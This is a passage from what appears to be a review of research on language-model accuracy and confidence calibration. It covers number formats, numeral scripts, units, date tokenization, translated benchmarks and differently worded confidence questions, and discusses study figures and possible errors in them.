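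The surrounding text often shows whether a mark separates thousands or decimals. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example 922.436,38 + 4.359. The first number contains both a period and a comma, and the decimal mark always comes last, so the period must separate thousands. The second number is therefore 4,359 in English notation, and the total is 926,795.38. A model that read 4.359 as a little over four would get 922,440.739. That is only 0.5% too low, so the error would be hard to spot from its size.

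If nothing in the text settles the matter, confidence should depend on how common each reading is in similar documents. Suppose a company's files come equally from a German and an American office. In the German files, 8% of the numbers look like this one, with one digit, a period and three more digits. In the American files, where such a number has three decimal places, only 2% do. The chance that 4.359 means more than four thousand is then:

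(0.5 × 0.08) / (0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.8

The right confidence also depends on the question. A model asked for the value should answer 4,359 with 80% confidence. If it is asked whether the value is greater than 3, both readings give the same answer, so the ambiguity should not lower its confidence.

A numeric date can be read as day-first or month-first, but a day above 12 rules out one of these readings. This settles 221 of the 365 dates in an ordinary year. Another 12, such as 05/05, mean the same either way, which leaves 132 ambiguous dates. Other dates in the document usually help resolve them. If it contains five more, spread randomly over the year, the chance that none has a day above 12 is (144/365)⁵, or about 1%.

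Errors from a misread convention come in groups. If a document has 20 ambiguous dates and a 70% chance of putting the day first, a model that reads them all as day-first will get all 20 right or all 20 wrong. A model that is 70% confident in each reading can still be well calibrated over many documents, but a test that takes hundreds of dates from only three or four documents cannot show this.

### The same sums in 20 scripts

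Many languages have their own digits. For example, 17 is written १७ in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Reddy and colleagues wrote 336 sums in ordinary digits and in 20 other scripts, with the rest of the prompt in English. They tested four large models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B) and five small ones.

The large models could read most of the scripts. They named the script correctly 94% to 96% of the time and converted 77% to 92% of numbers into ordinary digits, with no mistakes for most scripts. Yet their accuracy on the sums fell by about 66% to 87% on average when the sums used foreign digits. The small models could hardly read most of the scripts.

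Part of the drop may come from having to write the answer in unfamiliar digits. The prompt required the answer in the same script as the question, so a model that read १७ + ५ correctly but replied "22" instead of "२२" was marked wrong. The conversion test required only reading. Accepting answers in either script would show how much of the drop comes from calculating with unfamiliar digits.

Reddy and colleagues used a regression to estimate separately how each possible cause changed the odds of a right answer, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one. A tokenizer may need several tokens for a single digit in a rare script, and each extra token per digit multiplied the odds by 0.82. After the regression accounted for this, the odds were still 0.28 times as high for Perso-Arabic digits as for ordinary digits, and 0.03 times as high for Chinese numerals. The Chinese numerals were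 also a larger change than the other scripts, because they included characters for ten, hundred and ten thousand.

How often a script appears in training text explains some of these differences. In samples from four large training collections, 72.4% of digits were the ordinary 0–9 and 12.2% were Perso-Arabic, which had the smallest penalty. But Devanagari and Kannada had almost the same penalty, even though Devanagari made up 9.1% of digits and Kannada only 0.2%. The regression left out Gemini and five scripts because accuracy was too low to estimate their effects.

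Telling the model the name of the script made no noticeable difference, which makes sense if the model already recognises it. Writing the whole prompt in a language that uses the script raised the odds by a factor of 1.27. Adding a list that matched each digit to its ordinary form increased that factor to 1.79. This was the most helpful prompt, but it closed only part of the gap. For Devanagari, it would raise the odds from 0.14 to 0.24 times those for ordinary digits.

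### Commas, periods and apostrophes

In a second experiment, Reddy and colleagues kept the ordinary digits and wrote the same 336 sums in six number formats. The last column of the table uses their regression to show what accuracy to expect in each format if it is 90% in the first:

| Format | Share in training samples | Odds of a right answer, compared with the first format | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
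| 922,436.38 | 63.3% | 1.00 | 90% |
| 922 436.38 | 8.3% | 0.37 | 77% |
| 922'436,38 | 2.1% | 0.28 | 71% |
| 9,22,436.38 | 9.5% | 0.26 | 70% |
| 922 436,38 | 10.2% | 0.23 | 68% |
| 922.436,38 | 6.6% | 0.10 | 48% |

Performance was worst with the format that swaps the comma and the period, although the format with an apostrophe is rarer. Reddy and colleagues found that many of the period-separated digit groups in training text are things like IP addresses rather than quantities. The swap is also easier to misread, because a model that knows only the American convention can read 4.359 as a decimal slightly above four, whereas 4'359 has no meaning in that convention. The researchers had removed 55 sums whose numbers did not clearly fit one format, so true ambiguity probably explains little of the loss.

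Some of the loss came from having to write the answer in the same format as the question. When the researchers accepted an answer in any format, most of the large models did nearly as well as with unformatted numbers. Compared with accepting any format, requiring a matching one multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.45. With two worked examples in the prompt, the factor was 5.4. With a hint naming the separators, it was 0.93 in Reddy and colleagues' regression. This suggests that the hint made up for most of the loss from requiring a matching format, although they conclude that its effect was negligible.

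Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, with low accuracy in every format. It was also the only large model whose tokenizer was known to split numbers into single digits. GPT-4o and Llama group up to three digits, so `922,436.38` becomes `922`, `,`, `436`, `.` and `38`. Reddy and colleagues think tokenization contributed to Gemini's low scores but cannot fully explain them.

In earlier work, *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) used separators to make a model group digits from the right, as people do, writing 8302080 as 8,302,080 or even 8#302#080. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the direction of grouping mattered more than the choice of separator, which hardly mattered. Worked examples may therefore remove much of the difficulty of an unfamiliar separator.

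For all these sums, the prompts told the models to reply only with the answer, and the researchers did not test step-by-step reasoning or tools. An assistant that can run code could convert the numbers and calculate exactly, but it would still have to identify their format.

Translating a document before the model reads it can also introduce separator errors. *As Easy as 1, 2, 3* (2021) reports that translation systems often left separators unchanged where the target language uses them the other way round. Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, tested five models of up to about 8 billion parameters on numbers, dates and times in English and German sentences. They averaged 50.3%, with half the credit for the right value and half for the right format. Putting the formatting rules in the prompt raised the average to 53.3%. Specifying British English or standard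 German without the rules left it at about 50%.

### Graders that misread numbers

A grading program that expects English notation can make a model look less accurate than it is. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a grader that removed commas and treated any period as a decimal point. When a model correctly answered 114.200 in Greek notation, meaning 114,200, the grader read it as 114.2 and marked it wrong. One model gave six answers with a period as the thousands separator, and the grader rejected five that were right. The grader could also make the opposite mistake and read the decimal 3,5 as 35. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar fault in a widely available script for grading mathematics questions in several languages.

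A grader that misreads numbers can make a model look over-confident in one format even though its calibration has not changed. The grader that missed answers written after step-by-step reasoning could have the same effect.

### Prices per pound and distances in miles

*On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (Bui, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models on countries' economic output per person, food prices and distances between cities, varying the currency or unit in which the model had to answer. The questions about economic output covered 148 countries in 112 currencies.

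The score is 100 minus the average percentage error, with each error capped at 100%. An answer that is 24% too high scores 76, and one that is at least twice the true value scores 0. For Llama 3.3 70B, the score on food prices fell from 57 to 29 when the question asked for the price per pound instead of per kilogram. One possible mistake is giving the price of a kilogram as the price of a pound. A kilogram is about 2.2 pounds, so that answer would be about 120% too high and score 0. The same model lost only 4 points when distances changed from kilometres to miles.

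Models did much better when they could reason first. The table gives average scores for the models with at least 70 billion parameters, which the researchers asked either for a direct answer or for a short explanation first:

| Question and usual unit | Usual unit, direct answer | Other units, direct answer | Other units, explanation first | Extra cost of explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person, US dollars | 74.7 | 20.6 | 75.3 | 302% |
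| Food prices, kilograms | 54.3 | 22.2 | 50.0 | 206% |
| Food prices, pounds | 75.6 | 53.5 | 68.5 | 187% |
| City distances, kilometres | 72.8 | 30.6 | 69.9 | 210% |
| City distances, miles | 92.5 | 24.8 | 85.5 | 185% |

Reasoning recovered most of the loss for these models but made each answer about three to four times as expensive. The smaller models still scored 14% to 50% below their usual level after explaining. To answer in an unusual unit, a model has to recall the figure in the usual one, recall the conversion rate and multiply. It can't write out these steps when it answers directly.

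These questions test the model's recall of facts, so they are only indirect evidence about how it reads information in a prompt. If the prompt listed prices per kilogram, the model would not have to remember the price, only convert the units.

### Dates in pieces

Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) studied how tokenizers split dates in *Date Fragments*. Llama 3 splits 10271606, meaning 27 October 1606, into `102`, `716` and `06`, so none of the tokens is the month, the day or the year. They gave each date a fragmentation score, which is higher when a tokenizer splits these parts, loses separators or produces extra tokens.

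One study rewrote 1,050 questions in five to ten date formats each, which gave 6,500 test items. Ten models were right on 88% to 97% of the items that required judging whether two strings meant the same date. These scores may overstate the models' ability, since a model that always answered yes would also score well if most of the pairs matched. The models did worse when they had to use the dates. GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 53% on questions about events in a passage and 57% on adding or subtracting days.

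On the passage questions, reported accuracy is 6 to 17 points lower for dates without separators, such as 14032025, than for dates with them. These figures may contain copying errors, because a Phi model's three scores on dates without separators match, to two decimal places, the smallest Qwen model's scores on dates from three historical periods. Another set of three scores matches in the same way. The size of the effect and the reported correlation of −0.42 between fragmentation and accuracy across formats are therefore uncertain.

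*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* extends the test to five languages, with 750 questions per language, each in four date formats, for 15,000 items in total. In date addition and subtraction, greater fragmentation correlated strongly with lower accuracy in Hausa (−0.97) and Arabic (−0.89), but only weakly in English (−0.17). The researchers suggest that English training text contains enough fragmented dates for models to learn to reassemble them.

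In English, accuracy was more closely related to how the model represented time internally. The researchers tested how well linear formulas could recover the day, month and year from each model's internal activity, and combined the results into one score. That score had a correlation of 0.77 with accuracy in English but only 0.10 in Hausa. These correlations don't establish that better internal representations cause higher accuracy, and the low-resource group included only Hausa and Arabic. As in the experiments with sums, the researchers did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

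### Confidence is still unmeasured

None of these studies measured confidence alongside accuracy, and no other study of numerals, number formats, units or dates seems to have done so. The confidence lag for these changes is therefore unknown. Two other experiments give some idea of what might go wrong.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models of 4 to 32 billion parameters could tell which of two quantities in the prompt was larger, for example 110 cm or 1.2 m. The models did well when the quantities were far apart and much worse when they were close. Accuracy also tended to be lower when a question mixed metric and imperial units.

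Sasaki and colleagues measured how strongly each model preferred one answer using token probabilities, which are also the basis of token-probability confidence. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model comparing metric lengths, the real difference in length explained 69% of the variation in this preference. Two simple clues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82%. When one length was at most about 1.6 times the other, the clues explained 76% and the real difference only 2%. The 2% figure is low partly because the differences in this group were all small. Even so, the model's preference in these close cases depended mostly on clues that can point to the wrong answer, so its confidence may be a poor guide there, though the researchers did not test this.

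In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, that could run code to analyse tables. They changed the tables, sometimes in ways that kept the right answer the same, such as converting values to another unit and updating the label. After such changes, the models failed on 9% to 37% of the questions they had originally answered correctly. These figures are averages over 12 kinds of change, so they don't show how much harm unit conversion did on its own.

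Other changes left the question without a supported answer, for instance by giving two columns the same name. A model got full credit for refusing or asking for clarification, and half credit for pointing out the problem but answering anyway. The average credit was 0.46 out of 100 when the evidence was contradictory or had duplicate column names, compared with 16.5 when information was missing. The models almost always picked one interpretation and answered, and they might do the same with an ambiguous number like 4.359. They could still have expressed doubt if the researchers had asked for a confidence figure.

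The two date benchmarks could not detect over-confidence on ambiguous dates even if they recorded confidence, because their graders accept every valid reading. For example, if a model is asked for the date 10,000 days before 5/4/2025, both 18 November 1997 and 17 December 1997 count as correct. A better test would use documents whose country of origin is on record, remove the other clues to the date order, and accept only the reading the writer intended. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 70% confidence should then be right about 70% of the time.

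## The same questions in fourteen languages

Translating a question changes its words, grammar and tokens, so it is much more than a change of layout. Models have also seen far less text in some languages than in others. But many benchmarks have parallel translations, and researchers have used them to measure confidence and accuracy together on large sets of paired items. The studies of tables, code and number formats include no comparison this large.

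### Confidence fell half as far as accuracy

Du and colleagues tested 25 decision models, which choose from a list of options and return a probability for each. A smart-home app might use such a model to identify the command in a spoken request, and carry out the top option only if its probability is high enough. The top option's probability is the model's confidence, and it resembles token-probability confidence. The models don't state confidence in words.

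The models have 26 to 57 billion parameters and ranked near the top of a leaderboard whose public tests are all in English. They answered 1,880 English items and 23,746 matching items in 13 other languages. The items came from 19 sets of parallel questions on subjects ranging from school knowledge to harmful requests.

Every model was less accurate in each of the other languages than in English. On average, accuracy fell by 3.5 points and confidence by 1.8. The confidence lag, which is the drop in accuracy minus the drop in confidence, was positive in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language. It was clearly positive in 167 and clearly negative in only one. In English, average confidence was just 0.4 points above accuracy, so most of the over-confidence appeared only after translation.

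| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Confidence lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 2.7 |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 3.5 |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 2.3 |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 0.8 |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 0.3 |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 1.6 |

(The figures are in points, and some lags look 0.1 off because of rounding.)

Accuracy fell most in Tamil, but the lag was larger in Swahili because confidence fell less there. In Malay, accuracy and confidence both changed little, and the lag could be zero.

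The Tamil average combines two groups of models with very different results. The eight built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy, while none of the other 17 lost more than 5.7. The average lag in Tamil was 5.3 points for the Qwen3.8 models and 1.5 for the 13 built on Gemma 4. Qwen3.8 already had this weakness before it was tuned to make decisions.

A lag in confidence was common but not inevitable, and its size could differ between models with the same base. The top model on the leaderboard, karpo-decision-31B, is built on Gemma 4 and had an average lag of 2.4 points. Jeffan-31B-1710, which has the same base and ranked 17th, had a lag of 0.1 points.

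Accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points on reasoning tasks. On knowledge questions, accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by 3.3. On safety tasks, such as recognising toxic text, accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3. The gap between the two drops reached 11.6 points for safety tasks in Swahili and 8.4 for knowledge questions in Tamil.

Some of this lag may be the hard-easy effect, in which confidence changes less than accuracy when questions get harder. But the size of the accuracy loss doesn't determine the lag. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on both Belebele, a reading test, and PolyGuardPrompts, a test of recognising harmful requests, while confidence fell by 3.0 points on the first and 1.5 on the second. Du and colleagues did not compare the translations with harder English questions, so it is unclear how much of the lag is specific to language.

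### An English threshold in Tamil

Many applications use an acceptance threshold, a confidence above which they act on an answer without checking it. For each model, Du and colleagues found the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right. On average, 85% of the English answers met this threshold.

The same thresholds gave 92.6% accuracy in the other languages on average and 90.0% in Tamil. This means 10% of the accepted Tamil answers were wrong, twice the intended 5%. When the researchers set the thresholds on half of the items and tested them on the other half, accuracy in Tamil was almost the same, at 89.9%.

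Resetting the threshold for Tamil can restore 95% accuracy, but the model then accepts far fewer answers. The averages imply roughly the following for 1,000 Tamil questions:

| Threshold | Accepted answers | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Set in English | 800 | 80 |
| Reset for Tamil | 600 | 30 |

Under the stricter threshold, the user needs another 200 checks to catch 50 errors, because the other 150 answers are right.

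This is partly because fewer Tamil answers are right, and partly because confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC fell from 0.895 on the English versions to 0.853 in Tamil, and from 0.889 to 0.867 on average over the 13 languages. Suppose a wrong answer has 97% confidence and a right one has 92%. If a correction lowers both but keeps their order, any threshold that accepts the right answer will still accept the wrong one.

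Resetting a threshold also requires questions with known answers in the new language. Accuracy on the remaining items averaged 93.7% with 50 such questions and 94.7%, close to the target, with 200.

A shared threshold can also lead to uneven checking across languages. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, had small models answer questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, then passed the least confident answers to larger models. When they ranked answers from all four languages together by confidence, the share passed on differed by up to 30 points between languages. Passing on the same share from each language removed this gap with little loss of overall accuracy, but it could not make confidence more informative. On knowledge questions, low confidence was hardly better than chance at finding errors that the larger model would correct. The small models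 had fewer than 2 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

### A separate correction for each language

Du and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, a form of recalibration that adjusts the probabilities with a single number T:

new probability of an option ∝ (old probability)^(1/T)

The new probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1. A T above 1 brings them closer together. With T = 2, for example, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%, because the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are in the ratio 3 to 1. The most likely option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

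Fitting a separate T for each model and language on 500 questions reduced average ECE outside English from 0.041 to 0.029 and average over-confidence from 2.7 points to almost zero. Fitting on only 50 questions did not improve ECE.

Reusing the English T lowered average ECE only to 0.038 and left the models under-confident by 2.1 points. Two models built on Qwen3.5 raised this average, because their ECE rose from 0.048 to 0.136. For the other 23 models, the group averages imply that the English T lowered ECE from 0.040 to 0.030, compared with 0.024 for a T fitted to each language, so most of the improvement carried over from English. For the two Qwen3.5 models, even a T fitted to the language made calibration worse.

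These ECE scores pool all the tasks in a language, which can hide errors on single tasks. In Tamil, ECE was 0.050 with the tasks pooled and 0.095 when the researchers calculated it for each task and averaged the results. Small samples also push up the averaged figure, but a correction that works for a language as a whole could still fail on one task.

Training can also reduce the lag. Before tuning, Gemma 4's confidence was almost the same in every language, although its accuracy was 2.8 points lower outside English, and its lag was 3.0 points. Du and colleagues trained it on 24,000 questions to give the right option a high probability. The lag fell to 2.1 points with English questions alone and to 1.1 with questions in all the languages, though they treat differences of less than a point as noise. The accuracy gap between English and the other languages hardly changed.

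Other kinds of tuning can make calibration worse. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that training models to follow instructions left them badly calibrated in languages with little training text, even when the tuning data did not include those languages.

### When a language model translates the test

Humans wrote or translated 64% of the non-English items that Du and colleagues used. The benchmarks' creators had machine-translated another 15%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra translated the remaining 21% for the study.

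The results seemed to depend heavily on whether people or GPT-6 Astra had translated the questions. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points on the human translations, with a lag of 1.9 points, but by only 0.6 points on GPT-6 Astra's, with no lag. On safety tasks, accuracy fell by 15 points in Swahili, where people had translated the toxicity items, and by 5 points in Tamil, where GPT-6 Astra had. However, the human-translated and model-translated items also differed in language and subject.

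To isolate the effect, the researchers gave all 25 models the same questions in English, in a human translation and in GPT-6 Astra's translation. They used 100 questions from Belebele and 100 from XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another:

| Benchmark | English | Human translation | GPT-6 Astra's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| XNLI | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |

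The models were more accurate on GPT-6 Astra's version in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. Over-confidence usually fell too. On XNLI in Vietnamese, accuracy rose from 76.8% to 86.2% and over-confidence dropped from 8.2 points to 2.4.

Du and colleagues suggest that a language model's translations stay close to the English, which makes them easier for other models to read. If so, a test translated this way will make models look more accurate and better calibrated than they would be on text people write.

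Mistakes in the human translations are another possible cause. If a translator garbles the answer options, a model may choose the option that was right in English, with good reason to be confident, and still be marked wrong, which would look like over-confidence. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) checked 144 questions from MMMLU, a professional translation of MMLU. They found major defects in 38, including 23 whose options no longer matched the English.

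Du and colleagues used MMMLU as one of their sources, though they removed 237 misaligned MMLU items. Their comparison of translations did not include MMMLU, so the audit doesn't explain that result. No native speaker checked GPT-6 Astra's translations either. Having native speakers answer both versions would help, because equal scores would make faulty translation an unlikely cause of the difference in the models' results.

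Other tests of unfamiliar formats could have the same weakness. In Puerto and colleagues' experiments, for example, each model read code it had written itself from the original text. Code from another source might be harder to follow and leave the model more over-confident. The risk is smaller when a program converts CSV to JSON, because the conversion involves few choices about wording. But a generated table is usually tidier than a real one, which may have unclear column names or mix two date conventions. A test of calibration should therefore include some files that people produced in the format being tested.

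### Other kinds of confidence

Terranova and colleagues compared several kinds of confidence in 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Averaged over the models and kinds of confidence, ECE was lowest in English, and the difference from English was significant for every other language except French. Language still predicted ECE after they controlled for accuracy, so lower accuracy doesn't explain the whole gap.

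The differences between languages were small but consistent for token-probability and agreement confidence, while stated percentages showed a less regular pattern. Of 84 comparisons between pairs of languages, 46 were significant for token-probability confidence and only 10 for stated percentages. The researchers reported ECE by language but not whether confidence was too high or too low, so their results don't give a confidence lag.

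In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied token-probability confidence in eight families of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On MMMLU, seven of the eight had a lower ECE in English than their average across the other 14 languages. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.046 in English and an average of 0.231 in the others.

Llama's error was in the opposite direction from the one Du and colleagues found. Its accuracy fell from 61.2% in English to an average of 41.2% in the other languages, while its confidence fell from 58.8% to 34.5%. Confidence fell 4.3 points more than accuracy (a lag of −4.3 points), leaving the model under-confident.

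This result may depend on how the researchers calculated confidence. They describe it as the largest of four option probabilities that sum to 1, so it can't be below 25%. Yet Llama's average confidence was 23.2% in Chinese and 24.0% in Japanese. The figures therefore seem to be raw probabilities, which are lower than rescaled ones. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that using raw probabilities can give a very different ECE. Llama's calibration was still worse outside English when Zhou and colleagues scored the answers in two other ways, so that finding is more secure than the direction of the error.

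The averages also include languages in which a model could barely do the task. Mistral 7B got 0.1% of the questions right in Bengali, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably rarely gave an option letter. Zhou and colleagues warn against interpreting calibration when accuracy is at or below chance.

They also improved how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the last one normally produces the token probabilities. The researchers also measured the probability that earlier layers gave to the final answer. For most languages other than English, calibration was best a few layers before the end. Averaging the confidence from the better-calibrated layers for each language lowered Llama's ECE from 0.224 to 0.060 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73. Using a single temperature for all languages slightly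 worsened ECE, to 0.234, and left AUROC unchanged. The layer-averaging method needs access to the model's internal activity and about 500 questions with known answers per language.

To measure stated confidence, they asked Llama to rate its certainty from 1 to 9 and averaged the nine ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. On open-ended factual questions, ECE was 0.269 in English and 0.411 in other languages. On school mathematics, it was 0.128 and 0.238. The gap also appeared in this form of stated confidence, though they tested it on only one model.

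A phrase expressing confidence and its closest translation may not suggest the same probability. Terranova and colleagues had seven to ten native speakers of each language judge how confident an AI model sounded in 80 answers. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher ratings than most others to the phrases meant to sound least certain, and Japanese speakers gave lower ratings to those meant to sound confident. GPT-5 mini had written the phrases separately in each language, so the phrases themselves may have differed in strength. Either way, an application that converts "probably" into a percentage can't assume that the same figure suits the Japanese equivalent.

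Most comparisons between languages translate both the question and the request for confidence. Yeom and colleagues had ten small models judge the same answers and changed only the language of the request, using six languages. This shifted expected calibration error by up to 0.04.

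## How the model is asked for its confidence

Confidence requests can differ in language, scale, key word or the kind of reply requested, and a researcher comparing formats can easily introduce such differences by accident. For example, the researcher might request a `confidence` field between 0 and 1 in the JSON version of a test, but ask "How sure are you, from 0 to 100?" in the prose version. If the model's stated confidence then changes, the cause could be either the format of the evidence or the change in the question.

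Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 80% with prose to 70% with CSV, and its mean confidence depends on the question like this:

| Confidence question | Prose | CSV | Confidence lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 | 98% | 97% | 9 points |
| One of five labels, converted to a percentage | 85% | 76% | 1 point |

Asking for a number when the evidence is in prose and a label when it is in CSV would give a lag of −12 points. Swapping the questions would give a lag of 22 points. Using the same question for both formats prevents these errors, but the lag is still 9 points with one question and 1 point with the other, so a result from one question may not hold for another.

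Several earlier studies avoided the first problem. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for confidence in the same words after every prompt, although their program could not always read the reply. Voss describes one prompt for all four table formats. The decision models that Du and colleagues tested return probabilities without being asked for their confidence. The second problem remains wherever researchers tried only one way of asking.

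### Seven confidence questions

The first version of the study by Xia and colleagues covered nine models and five ways of measuring confidence, and a revision covered 11 models and ten ways. The models answered factual questions under ten similar prompts, such as "Answer the question with minimal words" and "Provide an answer with minimal words for the question". To have the models state their confidence, the researchers also wrote seven versions of the confidence question. In five of them, the model gave a number, and the versions varied the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 100% or 0 to 10) or the key word ("probability", "confidence" or "certainty"). In the other two, the model chose from 13 phrases, from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", and either wrote the phrase or picked its letter.

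The robustness score is 1 minus the average spread of confidence across prompts:

robustness = 1 − (1 / N) · Σᵢ SDⱼ(cᵢⱼ)

Here cᵢⱼ is the confidence in the answer to question i under prompt j, SDⱼ is the standard deviation over the prompts, and N is the number of questions. The scores for stated confidence given earlier, 0.986 and 0.913, come from the revised version. They correspond to average standard deviations of 1.4 points when the answer prompt changed and 8.7 points when the confidence question changed. The first would result if confidence were 95% under nine prompts and about 90% under the tenth, and the second if it were 95% under six confidence questions and 70% under the seventh.

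Picking a random number every time would score 0.728, so a high score is less impressive than it looks. However, a small part of the 8.7-point spread arises because the researchers converted phrases into numbers. They counted "Almost Certain" as 95%, so a model that was completely sure on all seven questions would still have a spread of 2.3 points.

For some answers, stated confidence also varied much more than the average suggests. GPT-4o correctly answered "Kiki" when asked for the name of the frog in the children's programme *Hector's House*. Its stated confidence was 90%, 90%, 70%, 70%, 70%, 5% and 95% under the seven questions. If these figures follow the study's order of questions, the model chose "Highly Unlikely" (5%) when it had to write a phrase and "Almost Certain" (95%) when it had to pick a letter.

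The design of the test may partly explain why the answer prompt had a small effect. The model answered first and received the confidence question in a second step. Xia and colleagues suggest that rewording the first prompt rarely changed the answer, so the model saw almost the same text in the second step each time. Replacing a paragraph with a CSV file would change that text much more, so 1.4 points is not an estimate of how much evidence format matters.

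Robustness measures only how steady the confidence is, so a model that always gave 100% would have a perfect score of 1. Something close to this happened on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure facts, where the stated confidence of the models trained to follow instructions had an average robustness of 0.98 but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.59.

Narrowing the range of confidence values also raises the score. For the frog question, GPT-4o's token-probability confidence ranged from 80% to 100% across the answer prompts. After Platt scaling, it ranged from 64% to 68%, but the prompts' confidences stayed in the same order.

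### A number, a label or a decision

Ghosh and colleagues made larger changes to the question. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual questions and mathematics problems, and measured confidence in three ways:

- a whole number from 0 to 100;
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea";
- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass.

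If all three methods measure the same underlying confidence, the model should give confident labels to answers it rates with high numbers, and it should rarely pass on them. Before the experiment, the researchers set a target of at least 0.60 for the rank correlation between each pair of methods. The correlation was 0.126 between numbers and labels, 0.247 between labels and decisions, and −0.069 between numbers and decisions.

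A correlation with a yes-or-no decision can't reach 1, because the decision has only two values. If the numbers were all different, the highest possible rank correlation would be about 0.87. That is well above the target, so this limit doesn't explain the results.

The models contradicted themselves most clearly when they stated high confidence and then passed. A model with probability p of being right can expect to score this much by answering:

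p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−2) = 3p − 2

The expected score from answering is positive when p, the probability of being correct, is above two thirds, so a model that is 90% confident should answer and expect to gain 0.7 points. Of the 15,000 confidence ratings the models gave, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the models passed on 26.8% of those questions, or about 3,500.

These passes could mean that the model doubted its answer despite the number it gave, or that it misunderstood the scoring. Small models may not work out that two thirds is the break-even point. Passing would often have been the right decision, though, because the models were rarely right on the 842 questions the researchers used to compare kinds of confidence.

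In that comparison, stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement confidence but only half the resolution. A classifier that used the model's internal activity fell between the two on both measures.

The low ECE depended partly on how the researchers obtained the confidence. They converted the five labels to probabilities, then apparently corrected these using questions with known answers. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, the corrected confidence never rose above 50%. Calibration would probably have looked very poor with the raw numbers. If those were as high on these 842 questions as on the full set, their mean was at least 79%, around 50 points above accuracy.

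The correction may account for some of the resolution that stated confidence had. Suppose a model labels every answer in two tasks "fairly confident", and gets 50% right in one and 10% in the other. Correcting each task separately turns that label into 50% for the first task and 10% for the second. The corrected confidence now differs between the tasks, although the model gave every answer the same label.

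### Two wordings for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet

Kale (2026), in *Look It Up*, found much closer agreement between two ways of asking for confidence. The study is mainly about when models search the web, but it also tested two prompts on 100 factual questions with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One prompt told the model to rate its confidence in the answer between 0 and 1, and the other told it to accompany the answer with a confidence score in the same range.

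| Model | Correlation without web search | Correlation with web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

With 100 questions, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.84 runs from about 0.77 to 0.89, so even at the high end, scores from two instructions that mean the same thing aren't perfectly correlated. A correlation of 0.85 leaves 28% of the variation in one set of scores unexplained by the other. Some of that could be random variation that would also appear if the model received the same prompt twice, but Kale doesn't report testing this.

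Other figures in the study contradict each other. It reports that GPT-5 answered 75.5% of the 783 questions correctly without search, or about 591. But in its breakdown of the 655 questions on which GPT-5 chose to search, only 237 of the answers given without searching were right. The other 354 correct answers would have to come from the remaining 128 questions. The correlations come from a separate test and may be unaffected, but they warrant some caution until someone repeats that test.

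### Why the results differ

The correlations from Kale are far higher than those from Ghosh and colleagues. Part of the contrast could come from the choice of statistic. Suppose a model answers four questions and states its confidence under three wordings:

| Wording | Confidence in the four answers | Mean | Correlation with wording A | Robustness, compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92%, 94%, 96%, 98% | 95% | | |
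| B | 72%, 74%, 76%, 78% | 75% | 1 | 0.900 |
| C | 96%, 92%, 98%, 94% | 95% | 0 | 0.985 |

Wording B lowers every confidence by 20 points but keeps the order, so its correlation with wording A is perfect. Wording C moves each confidence by at most 4 points but scrambles the order, so its correlation with A is zero. The robustness score nevertheless ranks C above B. Wording C is worse for someone who sends the least confident answers to a human checker, because they need the order to stay the same, while wording B is worse for someone measuring confidence lag, who needs the mean to stay the same.

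The numbers that Ghosh and colleagues collected were mostly 90 or higher, so tiny changes could reorder them, as with wording C. This may have lowered the correlations, but it doesn't explain why the models declined to answer so many questions after stating at least 90% confidence, since answering is the better choice at any confidence in that range. In Kale's test, the correlation could be high even if the mean shifted, as with wording B, and the study doesn't report the mean for each wording.

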